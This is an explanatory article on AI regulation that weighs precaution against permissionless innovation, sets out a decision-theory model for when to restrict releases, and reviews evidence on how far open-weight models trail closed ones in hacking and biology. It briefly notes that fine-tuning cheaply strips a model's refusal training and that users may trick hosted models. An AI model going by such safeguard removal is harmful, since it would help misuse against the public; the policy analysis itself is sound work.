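# Combining precaution and permissionless innovation in AI regulation, and controlled access to powerful open-weight models

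## What do precaution, permissionless innovation and open weights mean?

Debates about how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) draw on two older ideas about new technology. The precautionary principle is the view that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Permissionless innovation is the view that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear. Many AI policies combine the two by placing strict duties on a few dangerous systems or uses and leaving the rest alone. The combination is hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can take a model back once its developer has published it.

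Drug regulation in the United States illustrates precaution, and the launch of a website illustrates permissionless innovation. A company may not sell a new drug until it has run clinical trials, submitted data on risks, side effects and efficacy, and obtained approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law professor Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), considers this an especially potent form of precaution because the drug is banned until the manufacturer has made its case. Before 1962, an application succeeded unless the agency objected. By contrast, a person can launch a website without asking anyone's permission. If the site defrauds its visitors, they can sue, but only afterwards. The Internet Society, in *Permissionless Innovation*, credits this freedom with much of the internet's growth and denies that it was ever an attack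 on the rule of law.

### Three strengths of precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and writers have since produced more than twenty definitions of it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) arranges them on a scale from weak through strong to super-strong.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures". Principle 15 does not specify who bears the burden of proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, otherwise a severe critic of precaution, accepts this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and thinks it is close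 to a truism. He considers it useful against people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm before they will spend any money. He also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence a restriction.

Thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on the strong version at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998, and the Science and Environmental Health Network published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm is not serious, and does not mention cost. Most importantly, it requires whoever wants to carry on the activity to show that it is safe, rather than requiring the public to show that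 it is dangerous.

American chemicals law shows how much that burden can matter. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. By Sachs's count, it managed this for five chemicals in thirty-five years. Sachs wants the burden on the manufacturer, though he restores the word "serious" so that trivial dangers do not trigger the rule. Under his version, lawmakers could require a company to show that its product poses no substantial risk, or only that the benefits outweigh the risks. Until the company does so, they could impose anything from a warning label to a ban.

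The super-strong version leaves no such room. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where there is a risk of significant damage and science cannot settle its nature or likelihood, governments should stop the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, read literally, this demands more certainty than a criminal court needs to convict. An official text comes close to this wording. Under the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), where people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects of a risky activity, "the activities should not proceed". Sachs, the defender of strong precaution, rejects zero-risk standards of this kind.

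Arguments about the precautionary principle often go wrong because the two sides mean different versions of it. Sunstein's best-known objection is that the principle is paralysing because inaction and regulation both carry risks. That objection applies to the strong version of the principle, not to the Rio wording.

### Permissionless innovation and the innovation principle

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the fullest statement of the idea, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should generally permit experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. The burden of proof therefore rests on whoever wants to restrict the invention. Nobody has established who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation". In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017),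 an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer traces its spirit to the computer scientist and naval officer Grace Hopper, who remarked that it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission.

His main argument is that people learn what a technology is good for, and how it fails, largely by using it. A rule that forbids use until those questions are answered therefore removes the main way to answer them. The loss from such a rule is hard to see because it consists of products that nobody made. The precautionary principle he argues against, under which developers must prove that they "will not cause any harm", is much closer to Blackwelder's version than to Rio's.

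Thierer accepts some precautionary restrictions, such as government limits on uranium and bazookas. He argues that precaution can be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he applied a similar list to AI and judged that autonomous weapons met the test, some police profiling software perhaps did, and the great majority of AI applications did not.

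Precaution almost never applies to new dangers if a harm must have all five features on this list, but it applies fairly often if one or two are enough. Thierer's 2016 text mostly reads as requiring all five, while his 2022 text, which joins the features with "or", reads more as if one or two are enough. The difference matters for threats such as a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, which would be irreversible and catastrophic but which hardly anyone could show beforehand to be highly probable or immediate. The Rio Declaration was written for threats like this, which are both grave and uncertain, and much of the disagreement about powerful AI models concerns them too.

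The European Risk Forum, a Brussels body, proposed a related idea in October 2013. Its "innovation principle" says that whenever lawmakers consider legislation, they should assess and address its impact on innovation. *The Innovation Principle* (Leonard, 2016) presents the forum as a non-profit think tank and its principle as a companion to precaution. *Innovation principle trap* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2018), a critical briefing, calls the forum a lobby platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies that hoped to weaken EU chemicals law. Ministers in the Council of the EU backed the principle in May 2016 despite trade unions' concerns (Agence Europe, *Innovation as guiding principle for EU work is causing concern*, 2016).

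Like precaution, the innovation principle has weaker and stronger versions, depending on how one reads the word "address". On the weak reading, officials considering a new rule must count the inventions it would prevent or delay among its drawbacks. Kaivanto sees no reason for supporters of the Rio wording to object to this. On a stronger reading, officials must remove every negative effect on innovation, whatever the rule was meant to protect. Kaivanto places a 2019 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, at the far end of the scale, as the mirror image of super-strong precaution. In the report, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back concrete benefits, and that policymakers should reject precaution altogether.

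EU institutions have not settled on one reading of the innovation principle. The European Commission's 2019 *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle* found no clear legal basis for the principle, no widely accepted definition of it and little effect so far on EU law. The study recommended that the Commission state officially that the principle is not a programme of deregulation.

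### Rules before, remedies after, and mixtures of the two

Applying these principles involves choosing when to intervene. An ex-ante rule is a duty that someone must meet before releasing or using a model, such as a test, a licence or a safety report. An ex-post remedy is liability, a penalty or a correction after harm has occurred. Thierer lists existing remedies such as lawsuits for injury, class actions, contract law, consumer protection and the power of many agencies to order a recall.

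He prefers remedies to prior rules partly because regulators guess badly. They may forbid harmless things and miss harms that only experience reveals. One argument for requiring approval is that it gives a company a reason to study its product's dangers before anyone is hurt. Another is fairness, since under a system of remedies, as the Science and Environmental Health Network objected, victims have the difficult task of proving what injured them. Regulation usually combines the two approaches. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American think tank AEI, points out that even drug regulators keep watching a medicine after approval, since trials cannot reveal every side effect.

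A hybrid strategy deliberately combines both. It applies ex-ante rules above a threshold of risk or capability, and leaves activity below it free or subject only to ex-post remedies. Sachs's plan for regulating chemicals is an example from outside AI. "Precautionary triggers" would identify the most hazardous classes of chemicals. Manufacturers would have to prove these were safe, but a "regulatory offramp" would let a chemical stay on the market if its manufacturer could show how people might use it safely. Other chemicals would avoid the heavier review.

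Three settings distinguish one hybrid from another:

- **Who is covered.** Lawmakers can draw the line by the amount of computation that went into training a model, by what the model can do in tests, by the use someone makes of it, or by the size of the company.
- **When the duty falls.** It may bind a developer before training, before release, on discovery of a fault, or only once somebody has suffered harm.
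- **How much access the policy allows.** A developer might have to keep a model on its own servers, or share it only with vetted researchers, or might be free to publish it for download.

Governments can choose these settings independently. One government could require only the largest developers to test their models, then let them publish any model regardless of the results. Another could require the same developers to run the same tests but forbid downloads of any model that failed. Both would have a hybrid strategy, but the second would restrict open-weight developers much more.

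Supporters of precaution and supporters of permissionless innovation can agree that some risks call for precaution and others don't. Sachs concedes that strong precaution should not govern every risk and that ordinary lawsuits are suited to dangers that affect only a few parties. Thierer concedes that catastrophic and irreversible harms may need prior restraint. They still disagree about how many risks call for precaution and who has to prove that a risk does. Whether a single decision rule could settle that disagreement is a question for decision theory.

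### Weights and what happens when a developer publishes them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that runs them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. This is expensive and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can use the trained model without repeating that process.

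They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. The same procedure can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses how little money and effort this takes. It also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests did not detect the change.

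Hosted access is the alternative to open weights. The model stays on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive only the answers. The provider can monitor and limit traffic, fix the model quickly, or close an account.

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", which usually overstates how open it is. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code, under licences that do not restrict what people use it for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition for software, has also issued one for AI. According to Özcan and colleagues, the AI definition keeps the full standard of both science and software, requiring openness about code, data and methods, and freedom to modify and share. Developers of open-weight models typically publish the weights but withhold the training data or part of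 the code. Outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

For safety, the weights matter more than the label, because a person needs them to repurpose a model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the weights work just as well for someone who ignores it. Open-weight models also don't all pose the same problem. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were about 400 times the size of others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but a gap that large is a fair reason to treat some open-weight models differently from others.

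Publishing a model's weights differs from most product launches in two ways. Release is permanent, because people can keep copying and sharing the file even if the developer deletes the original. The model also runs on other people's machines, so the developer has no record of requests and no account to suspend.

Both facts bear on the choice between rules and remedies. Thierer's preference for remedies assumes that someone will notice a problem and correct it. That is often realistic for a hosted model. Once weights are published, a court can still punish the person who misused the model, and perhaps the developer too, but a recall order would work only on people who chose to obey it. This is why people who want light rules for most AI sometimes make an exception for the most capable open-weight models. How much danger such a release adds is an empirical question. Permanence also benefits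 users. A university that holds a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment years later on the same model, and no provider can withdraw it, alter it or raise its price.

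## Can one decision rule serve both precaution and innovation?

The economist Kaivanto argues that a single rule can serve both the precautionary principle and the innovation principle, provided supporters of each accept its weak version. The weak precautionary principle focuses on the harm from allowing something dangerous, and the weak innovation principle on the benefits lost by stopping something harmless. Kaivanto weighs both in one calculation taken from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for deciding from noisy data whether something is present. Depending on the result, the regulator should stop the innovation now, allow it now, or wait for better evidence.

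### How the calculation works

Suppose a new product is either harmless or harmful, and nobody knows which. Scientists test it and obtain a score. The scores of harmless products form a bell curve around 0, and those of harmful products form a bell curve of the same width around a higher number. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well current science can tell harmful products from harmless ones. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the test is no better than a coin toss. When d′ is 1, a harmful product outscores a harmless one about 76% of the time, and when d′ is 2, about 92%.

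The regulator chooses a cutoff, x*, and stops any product that scores above it. A low cutoff stops many harmless products, while a high one lets harmful products through. The best cutoff is the one with the lowest expected cost:

x* = (1/d′) × [ln(cost ratio) + ln(P(harmless) / P(harmful)) + d′²/2]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and P(harmful) is the probability of harm before the test. The cost ratio is the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless product divided by the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful one, with both costs measured relative to the right decision. As the cost ratio increases or harm becomes less likely, the cutoff rises and the regulator stops fewer products. The opposite changes lower the cutoff. If the first two terms cancel, the cutoff lies halfway between the two curves.

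Sometimes the numbers are so lopsided that hardly any test result could change the decision, and then there is no reason to delay it. Kaivanto expresses this with a tolerance, the largest chance of a contrary result that the regulator will accept:

- **Stop now** if a harmless product would have no more than that chance of scoring below the cutoff.
- **Allow now** if a harmful product would have no more than that chance of scoring above it.
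- **Wait and monitor** in all other cases, because the evidence could still decide the matter.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose d′ is 1, the probability of harm is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.05. The odds that the product is harmless are nine to one, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.20. Adding d′²/2, which is 0.5, gives a cutoff of 2.70 plus the logarithm of the cost ratio.

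| Cost ratio | Cutoff x* | Chance of stopping a harmless product | Chance of stopping a harmful product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.35% | 4.5% | Allow now |
| 1/9 | 0.50 | 30.9% | 69.1% | Wait and monitor |
| 1/100 | −1.91 | 97.2% | 99.8% | Stop now |

In the first row, the two mistakes are equally bad. A harmful product would reach the cutoff only 4.5% of the time, which is within the tolerance, so the regulator allows the product without further tests. In the last row, wrongly allowing the product is a hundred times as bad as wrongly stopping it. A harmless product would have only a 2.8% chance of scoring low enough to pass, so the regulator stops it. With these inputs, the regulator should wait whenever wrongly allowing the product would be between about 1.05 and 77 times as bad as wrongly stopping it.

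The middle row also shows why a regulator cannot simply borrow the standards of scientific journals. Researchers in many fields report an effect only if a result like theirs would occur less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. That convention ignores the consequences of a mistake. The best policy in the middle row gives a false alarm 31% of the time. Kaivanto regards the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between what scientists report and what policymakers need.

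Better science widens the range in which waiting makes sense. If d′ rises to 2 and the other inputs stay the same, the regulator should wait even when wrongly allowing the product is more than 1,700 times as bad as wrongly stopping it. If d′ is 0, tests provide no information and waiting never makes sense. The regulator should then stop the product if wrongly allowing it is more than nine times as bad as wrongly stopping it, and otherwise allow it. Kaivanto uses this limiting case to explain polarisation. People who have lost trust in science act as if d′ were 0, so a small disagreement about how bad each error is can lead some of them to favour a ban and others to favour no restrictions.

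The calculation does not determine whether the product is available during the wait. A regulator could keep a medicine off the market for another year, or let doctors prescribe it under observation and withdraw it if patients fall ill. Model weights cannot be withdrawn once released, so waiting means withholding them.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Wrongly allowing a release does more harm because the release is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice, whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it is worth in its natural state. Developers can postpone building but can't undo it. If society expects to learn the land's value, leaving it wild for now has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it keeps both choices open.

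*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. If the government waits and learns that the forest is very valuable, it preserves the forest and gains 320 in total, rather than the 140 it would gain by clearing it at that point. If it learns that the forest is worth little, it clears it and gains 140 rather than 60. If the two findings are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, while committing to preserve the forest forever is worth only 190. Clearing the forest immediately is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit study would set the threshold at 190.

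Publishing weights, like clearing the forest, cannot be undone. A regulator who permits a harmful release loses the chance to decide later with better tests, and Kaivanto adds the value of that chance to the loss from wrongly allowing the release. Companies face a similar choice about their own models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a firm that decides in each period whether to publish its AI model irreversibly or keep it closed with the option to publish in the next.

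Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime, as the OECD chapter points out. Thierer's argument that people learn about a technology mainly by using it is therefore a serious objection to waiting. Hosted access only partly meets this objection, because a provider learns how customers use the model but not what people would do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

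Expecting to learn more does not always favour early caution, either. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two economies exposed to the same pollutant, which builds up over time. One expects scientific news about the damage and the other does not. The prospect of news gives people a reason to postpone sacrifices that may prove unnecessary, but also a reason to limit exposure now, because heavy early use would leave them worse placed if the news were bad. In this model, the second reason outweighs the first only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich call such conditions restrictive but plausible. Gollier and Treich consider option value a weak economic basis for precaution, because other effects of this kind interfere.

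Releasing weights is closer to building on wild land than to the gradual build-up of a pollutant, because a single act closes off the alternative. The option-value argument is therefore stronger for weights than for most pollution. It supports a delay while people learn, with the length depending on how fast they learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a technology such as generative AI gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

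### The answer depends on the intervention

Judging whether precaution is justified requires specifying the intervention, because each intervention has its own downsides if it proves mistaken. For a pollutant, a regulator might compare several emission limits. Kaivanto suggests that the equivalent for AI is how widely a regulator lets the technology spread across countries and uses.

Banning a model and banning the publication of its weights therefore require separate calculations. In the invented example, suppose that wrongly allowing a harmful model causes a loss of 90 and wrongly banning a harmless one causes a loss of 10. The ratio is 1/9, so the regulator should wait before imposing a ban. Now suppose that the regulator forbids only publication of the weights, and users keep nine-tenths of the benefits through hosted access. Wrongly withholding the weights then causes a loss of 1. Although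 the danger and the scientific evidence are unchanged, the ratio falls to 1/90 and the cutoff to −1.80, so the regulator should block publication now.

This result depends on two assumptions that people could reasonably dispute. The first is that withholding the weights loses only a tenth of the benefit. Researchers who need to alter a model, or businesses that cannot send their data to a provider, may lose far more. The second is that withholding the weights prevents all the harm. If customers could still cause a quarter of the harm by tricking the hosted model into helping them, wrongly allowing publication would add only 67.5 to the damage. The ratio would then be 1/67.5, and the regulator should go back to waiting.

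Withholding a model also prevents less harm if dangerous users can obtain something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents an economic model in which withholding delays only people who lack another route to a comparable capability. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access. Commey notes that withholding can still be the better choice, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh this effect. The paper compares four policies and finds that each is best for some values of the economic model's inputs: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

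If several interventions pass the test for stopping now, Kaivanto would compare them using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which also counts the expense of carrying them out, and adopt the one with the largest net benefit, if that benefit is positive. A regulator who wants to combine measures has to make a new estimate of the costs for the combination, since the measures may interact.

### Regulatory sandboxes

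In the waiting range, regulators can use a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a new product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. The regulator may relax some rules for it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started a forerunner in 2012. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, during a wave of new payment and investment services. By 2024, a research database listed 142 active sandboxes worldwide. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI.

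A sandbox limits how much damage a mistake can do, which keeps the cost ratio out of the range where the regulator should stop the product immediately. The trial also produces evidence, which raises d′ and gives both the regulator and the company a better idea of the costs. The regulator can then approve the product, reject it or ask for changes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives a formal argument for moving a sandbox's boundaries only as the regulator becomes more or less confident that the technology is safe.

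In May 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. Officials testing such a device know what it is for, who will use it and roughly what an error would do to a patient. Kaivanto thinks they could not know this about a general-purpose model because its possible uses are open-ended. Careless users may misuse it, criminals may misuse it deliberately or hijack other people's accounts, and anyone may combine it with other tools. A regulator therefore cannot list all the possible interventions or the consequences of getting each one wrong. Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes for general-purpose models would need a different theoretical justification. Open weights add a simpler difficulty, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the sandbox trial ends.

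The same objection applies to Kaivanto's model when regulators use it for general-purpose AI. If they cannot list the possible losses from error for a sandbox trial, they cannot list them for a release of weights. Kaivanto accepts that the model is more useful as a structure for reasoning than as a formula to follow slavishly. Regulators could make the problem more manageable by examining one danger, such as help with biological weapons, and one intervention at a time. But they would still have to count every legitimate use that people would lose if the weights were wrongly withheld.

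### Precaution creates risks of its own

Regulators can also cause harm by acting. Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that strong precaution is paralysing, using cases from health and energy policy. Long drug trials protect some patients from unsafe medicines but deprive others of useful ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Costly rules leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the most pessimistic estimate he cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the arsenic limit might have caused about thirty deaths. Sunstein does not endorse that estimate. He argues only that someone who worries about worst cases has to count this one too.

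He attributes much of the appeal of strong precaution to mental habits. People feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

Kaivanto's method can account for these side effects. A danger created by the precaution makes wrongful stopping more harmful and rightful stopping less beneficial, and both changes raise the cutoff. The international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, had such side effects. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, some cost much more, and some warm the planet. A full assessment would count these as drawbacks of the phase-out. For a restriction on AI model weights, the drawbacks would include any attacks that defenders failed to stop because they lacked the model.

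Weighing costs and benefits doesn't necessarily favour permissionless innovation. Critics often say that precaution fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up too many of the gains from new technology. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues in reply that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes support a precautionary approach to AI once analysts account for how complex systems behave.

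### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people would reject any calculation of this kind because they hold what psychologists call a protected value, such as the belief that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a species. In the formula, a protected value acts as an infinite loss, so the answer is always to stop. If someone felt the same way about the freedom to run any software on a private computer, the answer would always be to allow it.

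Kaivanto excludes infinite costs because they conflict with the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of decision theory. Roughly, the axiom means that even a terrible outcome can be worth risking if its probability is small enough. People who reject it can clearly tell what their own values require, but they cannot reach a compromise with people who hold opposing values. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups who accept trade-offs will fight over the costs, the probabilities and the tolerance. The model could help Thierer and Sachs find out which of these inputs they disagree about, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

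### Unknown probabilities and worst cases

The most basic difficulty is that some of the probabilities may be unknowable. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Milton Friedman and other economists deny that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that a choice can imply a probability without the chooser knowing the odds, as the choices of his two Labradors do.

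Regulators can sometimes make a decision knowing only a range for the probability of harm. If, in the invented example, wrongly allowing a product were a thousand times as bad as wrongly stopping it, the regulator should stop the product whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.85%. A regulator who knew only that the probability was between 2% and 30% would therefore know enough to stop it. A range is less helpful when it is also uncertain how bad each mistake would be. If the possible harm includes human extinction, the result depends mostly on multiplying an enormous guess by a tiny one.

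An alternative for such cases is the maximin rule, which needs no probabilities. The regulator chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this made sense when three conditions all held: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the rejected options could lead to hardly acceptable outcomes. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

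In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. A society that spent money to remove every imaginable catastrophe might have nothing left for dangers that are less terrible but much more likely. He still finds maximin attractive in some cases. In his 2024 article, he answers the common complaint that it assumes infinite risk aversion by arguing that the complaint presupposes that people know the probabilities. Sunstein thinks the rule makes most sense when the worst case is much worse under one option than the other, the possible gains are similar, and choosing safety does not mean a very large loss. He also wants regulators to consider best cases, since a new technology may bring what he calls miracles.

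*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) applies maximin to AI with fewer reservations. Many AI researchers see a substantial risk of catastrophe, and Tokson, a law professor, argues that governments should regulate now without waiting for a precise estimate of it. He rejects the principle, defended in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He says this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. He allows that regulation could still be wrong if its uncertain costs outweighed the uncertain harms it prevented.

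Whether maximin justifies withholding a model's weights depends largely on Rawls's condition about the gains. According to Sunstein, eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A rule that kept one model's weights off the internet but allowed hosted access would give up much less, so maximin supports it more strongly than a halt to AI development. The argument is weaker if withholding weights could itself lead to catastrophe, for instance by letting a few companies or governments gain control of the most powerful systems. It is also weaker if existing models already let people do most of the damage that regulators fear from the release of a new model's weights.

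## How much danger do open weights add?

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A new open-weight model adds little if an equally capable one is already free to download, but the first to reach a new level of ability can add a lot. The risk therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and on whether any of the developer's safety measures still work once strangers have the weights.

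### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The best measurements concern hacking. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in this area. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

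AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as two closed models released four months earlier.

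The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just the ability to carry out a long plan.

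| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | Not published | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

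UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about half of these flaws into the most serious kind of attack, in which the intruder can run any code, but Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

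Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and Moonshot published its weights in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the lag has "broadly held" while the ability of freely available models has risen. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to show which model is better. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither broke into AISI's most difficult network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

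Other measurements roughly agree. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at about four months since January 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them early in 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

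A few months is a large gap at the current pace. AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, closed models four to seven months ahead of open ones can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

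None of these tests shows what would happen if a model attacked a well-defended company. The ranges have no human defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models in its July tests, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

### Biological weapons

No comparable series of measurements exists for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. On tests of laboratory knowledge, open-weight models have at times almost matched closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a comparison OpenAI made in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and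 troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well, and the top scores were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Closed models have improved since. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on knowledge tests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran in April 2026, before the model's release. According to *BioTIER* (2026), OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and therefore adds protections. If the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports between closed and open-weight models in general also applied to biology, open-weight models would reach the same level within the year, without those protections.

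But knowledge is only one part of making a weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that AI's help is large for finding information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for the whole process from idea to working agent. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI agents matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical steps. Their results were mixed where the work needed creativity, and they could not do the whole job. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still counts physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

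*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds early signs that automated laboratories could remove that constraint. The review leaves open whether an openly released model gives an attacker anything beyond published genetic sequences and search tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests looking at experts as well as beginners, since AI agents let a skilled person test many more designs. The evidence that open weights add danger is weaker for biology than for hacking, but the worst outcome in biology would be far more harmful.

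### What a lag is useful for

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Companies and governments with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download an equally good model. The lag also makes forecasting easier, because a government can test today's closed models instead of guessing what open-weight models will do next year. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

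A lag of four to seven months helps defenders prepare for hacking much more than for an engineered virus. A well-run company can install updates in that time, though many organisations are slower. Developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and distributing it to a whole population takes far longer.

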